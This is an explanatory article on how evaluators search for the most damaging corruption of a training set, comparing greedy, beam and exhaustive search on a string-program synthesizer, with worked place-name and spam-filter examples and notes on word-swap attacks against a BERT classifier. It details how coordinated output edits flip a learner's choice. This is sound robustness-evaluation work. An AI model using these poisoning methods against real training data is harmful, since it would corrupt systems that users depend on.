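# Greedy and beam search for worst-case training-data corruption, and why a failed greedy search does not show robustness

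## How evaluators search for the most damaging corruption of a training set

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of a machine-learning system's training data and inserts or modifies samples there. The earliest cases come from computer security. NIST lists an attack on automatic worm-signature generation in 2006 and one on spam filters in 2008. Poisoning is possible wherever a system trains on data that its owner did not write, such as data from crowdworkers, public repositories or a spreadsheet that several people edit.

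To find out how badly poisoning could hurt a particular learner, an evaluator looks for the few changes to the training set that do the most harm, retrains the learner on the changed set and measures how much worse it has become. Usually there are far too many possible changes to try them all. The simplest shortcut is greedy search, which makes the single most harmful change, keeps it, and then looks for the next one. But Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, showed that greedy search found no successful attack on tasks where two coordinated edits always broke the learner.

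### The learner, the edits and the budget

The learner S is a procedure that takes a training set and returns a model or a program. The clean training set E holds n examples, each an input paired with its correct output (in classification, its label). The learner returns S(E) from the clean set and S(E′) from a corrupted set E′. Most exact work on this problem assumes that S is deterministic, so the same data always give the same result. If training involves chance, the damage varies from run to run, so the evaluator has to average it over several retrainings on each corrupted set.

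An adversary can edit a training set in four ways, and Si and Zhang implement all of them:

- change an output, for example by marking a spam message as legitimate;
- change an input and leave its output alone;
- delete an example;
- insert a new one.

Which of these to allow depends on the situation. NIST treats "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker does not control the labels of the poisoned samples, as a separate category. An outsider can add data more easily than remove them, but deletion also models insertion in reverse. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) describes an analyst who suspects that an attacker contributed ten points but does not know which ones. The training set without the attacker's points would then be one of the sets left after removing ten points, so the analyst checks whether any such removal changes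 the prediction.

The corruption budget k is the largest number of examples that the adversary may change, add or delete. It is measured in examples, not characters, so rewriting an entire output uses no more of the budget than altering one letter of it. Si and Zhang justify this on the grounds that people supply such data row by row.

If outputs are strings of text, even an adversary with a limited budget could replace any one of them with infinitely many others, so the evaluator draws up a candidate pool, a finite list of edits that the search may try. Si and Zhang fill theirs with constants, pieces of the source text, and outputs that some program in the learner's language could produce. The counts below are for a pool with r replacements for each of the n examples.

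The search also needs a number to maximise. The damage of a corrupted set E′ is the accuracy of S(E) minus the accuracy of S(E′), both measured on held-out data that the adversary cannot alter. Statisticians who delete points from a regression instead track the shift in an estimated coefficient, and Drews and colleagues ask whether the prediction for one input changes. Accuracy is coarse by comparison. On ten held-out inputs it can take only eleven values, so many different corruptions will tie.

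Worst-case damage is then

D(k) = the maximum of damage(E′) over all E′ that differ from E by at most k edits.

D(0) is zero, and D(k) never falls as k grows, because every corruption that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. Other papers use the same definition under different names. For deletions from a regression, Huang, Burt and colleagues (*Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, 2024) use the term Maximum Influence Perturbation for the largest change that dropping at most a given fraction of the data can cause. Konrad and Kuschnig (*Finding Most Influential Sets*, 2026) look for the set of exactly k points whose removal moves the estimate most.

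Computing D(k) assumes an adversary who knows the learner and can rerun it at will. Security researchers call this a white-box attack. Few real attackers know this much, and NIST acknowledges that the assumptions are very strong, but the main reason to make them is to test a system against the worst case. An evaluator takes S as given and only has to find the maximum, while the designer of a learner would also like to choose S so that D(k) is small.

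It helps to treat the search method separately from everything defined so far, because two evaluators who agree on the learner, the pool, the budget and the damage score may still report opposite results if they search differently. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) make this separation in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of attacks that alter a text at test time. They break each attack into a goal, a set of permitted transformations, a set of constraints and a search method. Attacks on training data can be divided the same way.

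### Why random errors do not estimate D(k)

A test that needs less computation would be to corrupt the training set at random many times and measure how often the learner goes wrong. This estimates an average over corruptions, whereas D(k) is a maximum, and the average can be very low even when the maximum is very high.

Si and Zhang measured the gap on eight small tasks that they had picked for their brittleness. On every task, changing one well-chosen output cut held-out accuracy from 100% to 0%, so D(1) reached its maximum value. They then ran 200 random trials per task. Random typos did damage in 10.3% of trials. To check whether typos were the wrong kind of edit, they also tried random replacements from the pool that the attack had used, which succeeded in 11.0% of trials, and replacements matched to the attack in edit distance, which succeeded in 16.7%. An evaluator with only the random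 trials would have concluded that the learner survives more than four errors in five. That estimate is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but it is very little help in predicting the damage from an adversary who picks the error.

The average becomes even less informative with larger budgets. With 100 examples and three possible replacements for each, there are 44,550 ways to edit two examples. If only one of these pairs of edits causes damage, 200 random trials have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it.

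### Greedy, beam and exhaustive search

In all three methods, the evaluator scores a corruption by applying its edits to E, retraining the learner and recording the damage. A partial corruption is one that has not yet used up the budget, and the evaluator extends it by adding one edit from the pool to an example that is still unchanged.

Greedy search runs as follows.

1. Start from the clean set E.
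2. Score every extension of the current set by one edit.
3. Keep the extension with the highest damage and discard all the others.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the set contains k edits.

Beam search keeps several partial corruptions alive at once. Their number is the beam width, w.

1. Start with a beam that holds only the clean set E.
2. Score every one-edit extension of every member of the beam.
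3. Merge duplicates (the same two edits can arrive in either order), keep the w extensions with the highest damage and discard the rest.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the members of the beam contain k edits, and report the most damaging corruption scored along the way.

Published versions differ in small ways. For instance, Si and Zhang's procedure returns the best corruption in the final beam rather than the best from any round, so its result has exactly k edits.

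Exhaustive search scores every combination of one to k edits from the pool, with each edit on a different example, and reports the maximum.

Greedy and exhaustive search are the two ends of beam search. With w = 1 the beam holds one partial corruption and the two numbered procedures coincide; Roth and colleagues define greedy search in this way, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), on the generation of text by language models, has the same identity for decoding. At the other end, suppose w is so large that step 3 never throws anything away. After one round the beam holds all single edits, after two rounds all pairs, and after k rounds the search has scored everything that exhaustive search scores. For budgets that are small next to n, this takes a width of C(n, k−1)·r^(k−1), the number of partial corruptions that stand one edit short of the budget. (C(n, j) is the number of ways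 to choose j examples out of n.)

A toy example shows the differences. Suppose a spam filter is trained on five spam messages and two legitimate ones, and gives every future message the majority label. It labels everything spam, so if 70% of held-out messages are spam, its accuracy is 0.7. The adversary may flip training labels. A single flip changes the split from 5–2 to 4–3 or 6–1, which leaves spam in the majority, so D(1) = 0. Flipping two spam labels changes the split to 3–4, so the filter labels everything legitimate, accuracy falls to 0.3, and D(2) = 0.4.

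Greedy search with k = 2 first scores the seven single flips, and all of them score zero. If it breaks the tie by taking the first flip in the list, and the two legitimate messages come first, it flips one of those to spam. The count is then 6–1, which no second flip can overturn, so the search returns a damage of zero. A beam search of width 3 with the same tie-break also keeps the flip of the third message, which is spam, and finds the attack in the next round. A beam of width 2 misses the attack because it keeps only the flips of the two legitimate messages. Exhaustive search scores 28 corruptions and finds ten pairs that work.

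The result of a search depends on how it builds its set of edits, as well as on how many corruptions it tries. Greedy search finds k edits by adding one to the k−1 it has already chosen, and it never removes an edit. Konrad and Kuschnig point out that this assumes the worst sets are nested, each contained in the next. But the most damaging pair of edits may not include the most damaging single edit.

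### What each search costs

Scoring each candidate corruption takes one retraining, or one refit for a regression. Greedy search scores n·r extensions in the first round, (n−1)·r in the second, and so on, for a total of about k·n·r when the budget k is small. Beam search does this for each of its w members after the first round, so it needs up to about w times as many retrainings. The number of candidates that exhaustive search must score is the sum of C(n, j)·r^j over j from 1 to k.

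| Search | Retrainings, in general | Toy filter: n = 7, r = 1, k = 2 | n = 100, r = 3, k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | about k·n·r | 13 | 891 |
| Beam, w = 3 | up to about w·k·n·r | at most 25 | at most 2,073 |
| Exhaustive | sum of C(n, j)·r^j for j = 1 to k | 28 | 4,410,750 |

The toy filter's training set is small enough that there is no reason not to try every possible corruption. The same is true of many tasks in which a program learns from a handful of examples. With six examples, three possible replacements for each and a budget of two, there are 18 + 135 = 153 candidates, the same number that Si and Zhang list for their six-example tasks at that budget.

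Trying every possible corruption quickly becomes impractical. Deletion gives the fewest possibilities, because there is only one way to delete an example (r = 1). Even so, Drews and colleagues count 92 decision trees for removing up to two points from a set of 13, including the tree for the intact set. For removing up to ten points from 1,000, the number is about 10^23. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate how long it would take to try every choice of 10 points out of 100. At one microsecond per set, far less than most learners need, it would take roughly 200 days, and choosing 11 points would take about four and a half years. Huang and colleagues use the example of a microcredit trial with some 16,500 households. At one second per analysis, trying every way to drop 16 households would take more than 10^46 years, while greedy search would need about 264,000 analyses, or three days.

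Beam search requires an amount of computation between these figures, which the evaluator can adjust by changing w. The extensions in a round do not depend on one another, so she can also score them in parallel, as *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) proposes for a beam search over patterns of corrupted training data.

### What a search can establish

If a search finds a corrupted set within budget k that causes damage of 0.4, then D(k) is at least 0.4. Anyone can verify this by retraining the learner on that set, even if the search found it by random guessing.

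Now suppose that the search finds nothing. The highest damage that it saw is still a lower bound on D(k), but the bound is zero, and the evaluator knew that before she began. The general relation is

highest damage scored ≤ highest damage in the pool ≤ D(k),

and a gap can open at either sign. Greedy and beam search may leave one at the first, because they discard partial corruptions whose extensions they never score. Exhaustive search closes that gap and leaves the second, since a damaging edit may be missing from the pool. Only where the pool contains every edit that the threat model allows, as it easily does for deletions or for flips between two labels, does exhaustive search return D(k) itself.

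Drews and colleagues define a prediction as robust if it stays the same for every training set the adversary could have produced. A single such set that changes the prediction therefore disproves robustness, but checking only some of the sets and finding no change does not prove it. Proving robustness requires either checking every possible set or finding a certificate, a mathematical argument that covers all of them at once.

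Evaluators can wrongly infer robustness from a failed search. NIST describes a similar problem with evasion attacks, which alter inputs after training. Designers tested their defences against fairly weak adversaries, and stronger attacks later broke those defences.

The greedy search on the toy spam filter failed on a score plateau, a set of partial corruptions that all do equal damage, so the search could not use the score to choose among them. In *When Gravity Fails*, a study of local search on logic problems, Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz compare search on a plateau to a marble rolling at random on a surface without gravity until it finds an exit or runs out of momentum.

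## A program synthesizer that fails only after two coordinated edits

In a preprint from July 2026, Si and Zhang measured how often greedy search fails on a score plateau. They attacked a program synthesizer, which takes examples and returns a short program. They could build tasks where they knew beforehand how many edits an attack would need, and the tasks were small enough to check every result by exhaustive search.

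### Programming by example

In programming by example, a user supplies a few inputs together with the outputs she wants, and the synthesizer looks for a program that turns one into the other. The best-known use is in spreadsheets. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, described an add-in for Microsoft Excel that completes a column once the user has filled in a few cells. He had studied spreadsheet help forums and found that people who could not program mostly explained what they wanted by posting examples. Millions of people now have access to systems of this kind, according to *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*

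A few examples rarely determine which program the user has in mind. In one forum exchange that Gulwani retells, a user wanted to extract phone numbers from longer strings. An expert first suggested taking the 12 characters after the first closing bracket, but the user's second row had no bracket. The expert then suggested counting outwards from the first hyphen, which failed on a row that contained a hyphenated name. A third program, which searched for the pattern of a phone number, worked. All three programs gave the right answer on the first row. Raza and Gulwani (2018), in *Disjunctive Program Synthesis*, call this ambiguity a key challenge for the field, because the synthesizer has to rank the many programs that fit the examples and often picks one that fails on new inputs. Gulwani's add-in ranks simpler programs higher.

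The training sets are also very small. None of the scenarios in Gulwani's tests took more than ten examples, so one wrong row can be a large share of the training data. Si and Zhang imagine a shared workbook that standardizes payment records. A co-editor, or someone using a stolen account, changes one of the example outputs, and the synthesizer returns a program that cuts off the end of every account number. They do not claim that anyone has done this.

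### How the synthesizer chooses a program

Si and Zhang's synthesizer works in a string-editing language that is small enough by design for exhaustive search to be feasible. The basic operations extract a word, initial, prefix or suffix; insert a constant; or convert between upper and lower case. A program joins the results of several operations.

Given a training set E, the synthesizer goes through the programs in the language and returns

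S(E) = the program p with the smallest (ℓ(p), c(p), τ(p)).

Here ℓ(p) is the training loss, the number of examples in E for which p's output differs from the one in the training set. c(p) is a complexity score, lower for simpler programs, and τ(p) is the program's position in a fixed list. The synthesizer compares these entries in order, so complexity matters only between programs with equal loss, and list position matters only if their complexity is also equal. The same examples therefore always give the same program.

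*Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data* (Handa and Rinard, 2020) had already defined a rule of this form for data that contain mistakes. The rule minimises the loss first and then the complexity. If a synthesizer must fit every example, one typo can leave it with no program or a convoluted one. A synthesizer that counts mismatches can return the program that fits all the other rows.

Gulwani's add-in handles typos differently. It groups rows that a single expression can explain, then flags a row for the user if that row is alone in its group and the add-in can't find a condition that sets it apart. In his example, the user had typed "Kimberley" for "Kimberly". This check covers only rows that are alone in their group, so two wrong rows that follow the same wrong pattern could escape it.

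### The margin and the corruption threshold

The target is the program the user intends, and a rival is any program that behaves differently. The target has zero loss on the clean training set. A rival may also be correct on many examples, and those examples don't distinguish it from the target. The margin, μ, is the number of training examples on which the two programs give different outputs, so it equals the rival's loss on the clean set.

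Suppose that the adversary picks k of these μ examples and replaces each output with the one that the rival would produce. Each edit adds one error to the target and removes one from the rival, so that afterwards

loss of the target = k, and loss of the rival = μ − k.

The synthesizer prefers the rival as soon as μ − k is smaller than k, which means that k has to exceed half the margin. If k is exactly half the margin, the losses are equal, and the cost and then the fixed list decide. The corruption threshold for this pair of programs is the smallest k at which the rival comes out ahead:

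- if the target wins ties, the threshold is μ/2 rounded down, plus one;
- if the rival wins ties, it is μ/2 rounded up.

Si and Zhang prove this as a theorem about one particular attack, which copies the rival's outputs, but it is easy to see that no other way of editing outputs needs fewer edits. The gap between the two losses starts at μ. Copying the rival's output closes it by two. Writing any other wrong output in the same row closes it by one, because both programs are then wrong there, and editing a row on which the programs agree adds an error to both and leaves the gap as it was. (Deleting a row on which they disagree also closes it by only one.)

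A real language contains many rival programs, and the evaluator wants the lowest threshold among them. Si and Zhang take the minimum over the rivals in their candidate pool. They then run the synthesizer on the corrupted set to check which program it returns, since a third program could fit the edited examples better than either of the two.

The table gives the losses for the three margins that they tested.

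| Edits towards the rival | Margin 1 (target, rival) | Margin 2 (target, rival) | Margin 3 (target, rival) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | – | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |

At margin 1, a single edit puts the rival ahead. At margin 2, the first edit produces a tie, so if the target wins ties, the synthesizer returns the right program until a second edit is made. At margin 3, the rival is one error behind after the first edit and one error ahead after the second. The same arithmetic applies to the toy spam filter in the previous section, where five spam messages against two legitimate ones give a lead of three, and flipping a spam label cuts it by two.

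At margin 2, the tie-break determines whether one edit is enough. Si and Zhang introduce their attack with a training set of two rows, in which "Ada Lovelace" gives "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" gives "Grace". The target program returns the first word and the rival returns the second, so the margin is 2. If the adversary changes the output "Grace" to "Hopper", each program fits one row. A synthesizer that ranks the second-word program higher then returns "Turing" for "Alan Turing".

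Changing the tie-break would only move the problem to other users. Someone who wants the second word could then get the higher-ranked first-word program when the data is corrupted. Si and Zhang generalize this. If the clean training sets of two possible targets differ in at most 2k outputs, there is a corrupted set within k edits of both. A deterministic synthesizer returns the same program for that set whichever target the user had in mind, so it must be wrong for one of them. At margin 2, one edit (k = 1) is enough.

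The same dependence appeared with a noise-tolerant rule, modelled on Handa and Rinard's work, that looks for the simplest program that gets at most a set number of examples wrong. Under attack, its accuracy was 100% on tasks where the cost order favoured the target, compared with zero for the ordinary synthesizer, but both had zero accuracy on tasks where the order favoured the rival.

### A task with six rows

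Suppose a user wants the first word of a two-word place name and gives six examples. The synthesizer chooses between two programs, one that returns the first word and one that returns the second, and it prefers the first-word program if they tie. In four of the examples the two words are the same, so only "Hong Kong" and "San Marino" distinguish the programs. The first-word program fits all six examples and the second-word program fits four, so the margin is 2.

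| Input | Clean output | After one edit | After two edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bora Bora | Bora | Bora | Bora |
| Pago Pago | Pago | Pago | Pago |
| Walla Walla | Walla | Walla | Walla |
| Baden Baden | Baden | Baden | Baden |
| Hong Kong | Hong | **Kong** | **Kong** |
| San Marino | San | San | **Marino** |
| *Errors of "first word"* | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *Errors of "second word"* | 2 | 1 | 0 |

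After the first edit, the synthesizer still returns the first-word program, so its accuracy on held-out place names stays at 100%. After the second, it returns the second-word program, which fits all six rows. If the held-out names are like "Sri Lanka" and "El Paso", accuracy falls to 0%.

If the candidate pool contains three wrong outputs for each row, including "Kong" for Hong Kong and "Marino" for San Marino, there are 18 possible first edits, and all of them score zero damage. Twelve change a row with a doubled name, which adds an error to both programs. Four put another wrong word in one of the last two rows, which leaves the first-word program with one fewer error than the other. The remaining two, "Kong" and "Marino", produce the tie.

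Greedy search has to keep one of these 18 edits, which all have the same score. If it keeps one that changes the output for "Bora Bora", the first-word program has one error and the second-word program has three, so the remaining edit can at best bring both to two. That is another tie, so the synthesizer returns the first-word program again, and the search reports zero damage even though the true worst case at this budget is total failure.

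### What the three searches found

Si and Zhang generated tasks of this kind by constructing a target and a rival that differ on a chosen number of training examples. The training sets held five examples for margin 1, six for margin 2 and seven for margin 3, with 30 tasks for each combination of margin and budget. They then looked for damaging output edits using greedy search, beam search with width 32, and exhaustive search over the candidate pool. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered the returned program's accuracy. Because they had constructed the targets, they could compare programs on every input in a finite set, as well as on a held-out sample.

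| Margin | Examples | Budget | Corruptions in the pool | Exhaustive | Beam, w = 32 | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 153 | 100% | 100% | **0%** |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 210 | 100% | 100% | **0%** |

With a budget of one, all three searches try every possible single edit. The budget-1 rows therefore can't show which search is better, but they confirm the theorem's thresholds. They also show that the target won ties in the margin-2 tasks, since otherwise one edit would have been enough.

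The searches can only differ in the two rows with a budget of two. On those 60 tasks, exhaustive search always found an attack, and so did beam search, which had room to keep every possible first edit. Greedy search found none. An evaluator who relied on greedy search would have wrongly reported that the synthesizer withstood two corrupted examples on all 60 tasks. The undetected damage was severe. In another experiment on margin-2 tasks, Si and Zhang aimed a two-edit attack at a defended version of the synthesizer, and the corrupted examples also reduced the undefended version's accuracy to zero.

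### Why greedy search failed

Si and Zhang attribute the failure to a plateau. The damage score depends only on which program the synthesizer returns, so it stays at zero until the second edit changes the order of the losses.

Ranking edits by the remaining gap between the rival's loss and the target's would have helped. In the six-row task, the gap is two on the clean set. Changing "Hong" to "Kong" reduces it to zero, and no other edit to that row, or to any row with a doubled name, reduces it as much. Greedy search would therefore choose this edit or its counterpart for San Marino, then take the other in the next round. The failure came from combining greedy search with a score that counts only completed attacks. An evaluator who knows the learner well enough to compute the gap can skip the search, pick a rival and copy its outputs into the training set until the threshold is reached.

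Si and Zhang do not specify how their greedy search breaks ties, or whether it stops when no edit improves the score. If it stops at zero gain, it never makes a first edit on these tasks. If it breaks ties by keeping the first edit in the list, its success depends on the order of the rows, and in the six-row task it would succeed if the Hong Kong row came first.

Breaking ties at random would probably have produced some successes. In the six-row task, 6 of the 18 possible first edits change one of the two rows that matter, and after any of these some second edit completes the attack. (Only one of the two outputs has to be the rival's, as long as the other is also wrong.) A greedy search with random tie-breaks would therefore succeed about one time in three. If the real candidate pools were similar, its chance of failing on all 30 margin-2 tasks would be about five in a million. More likely,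 the search stopped early or its fixed order happened to put unhelpful edits first. The 0% success rate is therefore partly due to this implementation, though any greedy search using the same damage score would encounter the plateau on these tasks.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment does not estimate how often greedy search fails in practice, because Si and Zhang chose the margins and could tell from the theorem which tasks two edits would break. Running 30 tasks in each setting mainly checks that the code's behavior matches the theorem, so running more would have added little. They report the comparison with greedy search only for these constructed tasks, although they ran other attacks on public benchmarks.

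Low margins may also be uncommon. One-edit attacks succeeded on none of the tasks generated with five varied examples instead of a planned margin, in any of five repetitions with different random seeds. When examples are varied, many of them tend to rule out the same rival program. The six-row task above is fragile because four of its examples are nearly useless for telling the two programs apart. A careful user would notice this and add a few more names like "Hong Kong".

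The experiment also comes from a single preprint by two researchers, who wrote the synthesizer, the tasks and all three searches. Their string language is much smaller than those of commercial tools, and they leave tests on such tools to future work. The theorem is more likely than the success rates to hold for other synthesizers, since its proof assumes only that the learner picks the program with the fewest errors and breaks ties in a fixed way.

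### Random edits

Greedy search did find every attack that needed only one edit. Random corruption, which takes even less compute, missed most of those too, and it did even worse on the 30 generated margin-1 tasks than on the eight hand-picked tasks from the previous section.

| Edit to one example | Eight hand-picked tasks | 30 margin-1 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by the attack | 100% | 100% |
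| Random typo | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Random output from the attack's pool | 11.0% | 0.7% |
| Random output matched in edit distance | 16.7% | 6.5% |

Typos do little damage because a misspelt output matches neither the target's output nor the rival's. In a margin-1 task, a typo in the one decisive row gives each program one error, so the result doesn't change if the target wins ties, as it did in the margin-2 tasks. To change the result, an edit must replace the output in that row with the rival's output, which a typo will almost never do.

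These percentages are averages over 200 trials per task. An evaluator would learn more from the worst trial than from the average. At a success rate of 6.5%, 200 draws would almost certainly include a damaging one, and in a pool of 15 edits they would come close to an exhaustive search. A search using typos would probably still find nothing, because typos hardly ever produce the output that the attack needs.

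Handa and Rinard tested how many uncoordinated errors a synthesizer can tolerate by deleting one character from some of the outputs in each of 16 string tasks and recording how many intact outputs it needed. Using the rule that counts mismatches, the synthesizer recovered the right program on one six-example task with four outputs damaged, and on a seven-example task with six damaged. Only one of the 16 tasks needed every output intact. Yet an adversary can break a six-example task of margin 2 with two edits, because both edits support the same rival program. The deletions do less harm because a damaged output usually counts equally against every simple program.

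Their follow-up, *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (2021), treats the inputs as random draws and studies when a synthesizer will recover the program behind the data. According to the summary in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Datasets using Abstraction Refinement Based Optimization* (2021), the synthesizer converges on the correct program for suitable combinations of noise and loss function if it receives enough noisy examples. That guarantee does not cover an adversary who chooses which of six examples to corrupt.

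## How wide the beam must be when many edits score the same

Si and Zhang's beam search found every two-edit attack that exhaustive search found, and they use it for tasks too large to search exhaustively. However, the candidate counts in their paper imply that the two searches tried the same corruptions, so the match does not show how well beam search works when it has to discard some first edits.

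### What a width of 32 tested

With a budget of one, the searches had 18 candidates on tasks with six examples and 21 on tasks with seven, or three replacement outputs per example. That also explains the 153 candidates at budget two on the six-example tasks, as worked out earlier, and the 210 on the seven-example tasks, since 21 + C(7,2)·3² = 210. A beam of width 32 kept all 18 or 21 first edits, so it scored every possible pair in the second round. Si and Zhang do not say this, but it follows from their numbers.

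The beam search may even have required more retrainings than exhaustive search. Each of the 18 first edits has 15 possible second edits, which makes 270 extensions, with every pair appearing twice, once in each order. Si and Zhang's pseudocode retrains the synthesizer on each extension before adding it to the new beam. Unless their code reuses earlier results, the beam search takes 288 retrainings, compared with 153 for exhaustive search. With seven examples, it takes 399, compared with 210.

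### What a narrower beam would have found

On the margin-2 tasks, all 18 first edits score zero damage. Suppose the search breaks ties at random, there is one rival program, and the only useful first edits are the two that copy the rival's output into a row where the two programs differ. A beam of width w misses the attack only if it fills up entirely from the other 16 edits, so

probability of success = 1 − (18 − w)(17 − w) / (18·17).

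This is about 0.11 for greedy search (w = 1), 0.41 at width 4 and 0.76 at width 9.

These figures are too low for the place-name task in the previous section, where six of the 18 first edits are useful. At margin 3, two edits are enough only if both copy the rival, so three of the 21 first edits are useful.

| Beam width | Margin 2, two useful edits of 18 | Margin 2, six useful edits of 18 | Margin 3, three useful edits of 21 |
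| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (greedy) | 11% | 33% | 14% |
| 4 | 41% | 84% | 49% |
| 9 | 76% | over 99% | 83% |
| 16 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Width that guarantees success | 17 | 13 | 19 |

A narrow beam saves few retrainings on tasks this small. A beam of width 9 needs 18 + 9·15 = 153 retrainings if it does not merge duplicates. Exhaustive search needs the same number and always finds the worst corruption.

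If the search breaks ties in a fixed order instead, it either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, analysed the same problem for A*, a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest path through a graph. In one construction, M + 1 states tie, and all but one are dead ends. Random choice tries M/2 dead ends on average. Taking the oldest state first tries none or all M, depending on whether the state that leads to the goal was added first or last, and taking the newest first does the reverse. Fukunaga proves that for any two of nine standard tie-breaking rules, there are problems on which each beats the other by an arbitrarily large margin. An evaluator therefore can't solve the problem by finding the right fixed order, but random choice at least lets her estimate how often the search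 will miss.

### Ties multiply with each further edit

An attack that needs three edits has to get through two rounds in which edits have tied scores. A task with margin 5, nine examples and three replacements for each example continues the pattern of Si and Zhang's tasks. If the target wins ties, the threshold for this task is three edits, and all three must copy the rival.

There are 27 possible first edits, which all fit in a beam of 32. But there are C(9,2)·3² = 324 pairs of edits, all with zero damage, and the beam can keep only 32 of them. Only ten of these pairs can still lead to an attack, because they copy the rival into two of the five decisive rows. If the beam picks its 32 pairs at random, it keeps at least one of the ten about 65% of the time. It would need a width of 315 to be certain of keeping one. So the width that matched exhaustive search perfectly at budget two would miss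 about a third of the attacks here.

Larger training sets make this worse. The table shows how many partial corruptions are one edit short of the attack for 20 examples with three replacements each, at the largest margin for each threshold.

| Edits needed | Margin | Tied sets one edit short | Useful sets among them | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 60 | 3 | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,710 | 10 | 1 in 171 |
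| 4 | 7 | 30,780 | 35 | about 1 in 880 |

### Widening the beam, or using its slots better

The simplest remedy is a wider beam, but the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the width. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, measured this for an attack that replaces words in a text to fool a trained classifier. On 30 passages, a beam of width 10 succeeded 93% of the time with about 530 queries to the classifier per passage. Width 20 succeeded every time with about 1,330 queries, so width 100, which took 16,500, could only improve how closely the altered text resembled the original. They also raised the number of replacements per word along with the width, which explains part of the increase in queries. A search over training data would have to retrain the model for each query,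 whereas this attack only had to run a finished model once.

Merging duplicates takes almost no extra compute. The search keeps a list of the sets of edits it has already scored and skips any that come up again. This saves few slots when many corruptions score the same. In the nine-example task above, the two orderings of 324 pairs give 648 entries, and 32 random picks from these would contain less than one repeat on average. It saves more when the score distinguishes between corruptions, because the two orderings of a pair still tie and so rank next to each other. A beam of 32 may then hold only 16 different pairs. With three edits, each set can be reached in six orders, so the beam could hold only five or six different sets.

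Different corruptions can also have the same effect on the learner. For example, replacing "Bora" with either of two strings that no program in the language produces leaves the synthesizer in the same position. *CrossBeam* (2022) reports a similar problem in a system that builds programs out of smaller expressions. Beam search stalled because it kept proposing expressions with values it had already explored. It was more efficient at the start, but sampling without replacement to look for new values solved more tasks in the long run.

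An evaluator can also make the beam diverse, for instance by keeping one edit per row. In the place-name task, a beam of six would always include a decisive row and so always find the attack, compared with 95% for six edits chosen at random. At margin 3, where the edit must also be the right one of three, a beam with one random edit in each of the seven rows succeeds 70% of the time, slightly less than the 73% for seven edits chosen at random regardless of row. Diversity therefore helps if it separates useful edits from useless ones, and the evaluator may not know beforehand which differences do that. Asai and Fukunaga (*Exploration among and within Plateaus in Greedy Best-First Search*, 2017) found that a method for diversifying the search within and between plateaus significantly improved performance in several automated planning domains.

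### A score that registers partial progress

All of these remedies accept that the score doesn't distinguish between first edits, but a finer score removes the tie. For the synthesizer, the obvious choice is the gap between the rival's errors and the target's. With that score, greedy search would have found the attack on the place-name task. It also works on a margin-3 task with seven rows, where the 21 possible first edits look like this.

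| First edit | Number of edits | Errors (target, rival) | Damage | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival's output in a decisive row | 3 | 1, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Another wrong output in a decisive row | 6 | 1, 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Any edit to one of the other four rows | 12 | 1, 4 | 0 | 3 |

A greedy search that minimises the gap first chooses one of the three edits in the top row, all of which lead to an attack. In the second round it copies the rival's output into another decisive row, which completes the attack. The search succeeds every time and scores 21 + 18 = 39 candidates, compared with 210 for exhaustive search.

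The gap works well here because it measures the remaining distance exactly. If the pool contains the rival's outputs and the target wins ties, the number of edits still needed is half the gap, rounded down, plus one. Fukunaga proves a related result for A* on problems where all steps have equal weight. If the estimate of the remaining distance is exact from some point onwards, a search that always gives priority to the lowest estimate takes no unnecessary steps from there.

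Computing the gap adds little work, since Si and Zhang's synthesizer already stores what each program outputs on the training examples. But the evaluator needs access to those outputs and must know which rival to aim at. The rival with the smallest margin may differ from the target on only a few unusual inputs, so the search would reach it quickly but do almost no damage. She could run the search once for each promising rival, or rank by damage first and use the gap only to break ties. The second option solves the margin-3 task, because all the first edits tie on damage. A finer score can also mislead the search. *Narcissus* (2026), which guides a program synthesizer with scores derived from a language model's proposals, warns that a beam can lose the solution if this happens early.

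Most classifiers output probabilities, which already provide a graded score. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods for attacks that swap words in a text at test time, ranking each altered text by how much it lowered the model's probability for the correct label. Against a BERT language model trained to classify business and film reviews, widening the beam from 1 to 8 raised the success rate by 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points and took three to seven times as many queries. Greedy search did not collapse as it did on the synthesizer, probably because a single word swap usually changes the probability a little even if the label stays the same.

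Greedy search can still miss many successful edits. In one of the six comparisons, on business reviews, greedy search succeeded on 63.2% of texts and a beam of 8 on 67.3%, but particle swarm optimization, which evolves a population of 60 altered texts, reached 74.9%. Yoo and colleagues could see how much the narrower searches had missed only because they ran a different kind of search on the same set of permitted edits.

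### Why a wider beam can find less

Roth and colleagues state the usual rule that larger beam widths find better solutions. This is true on average, but a particular increase in width can make the result worse.

Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022), in *Beam Search*, measured how often a wider beam gives a longer solution on 100 instances of the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. They searched for the shortest solution using every beam width from 30 to 1,000. On average, 30% of the widths gave a longer solution than the width just below. The share ranged from 5% to 44% across the puzzles.

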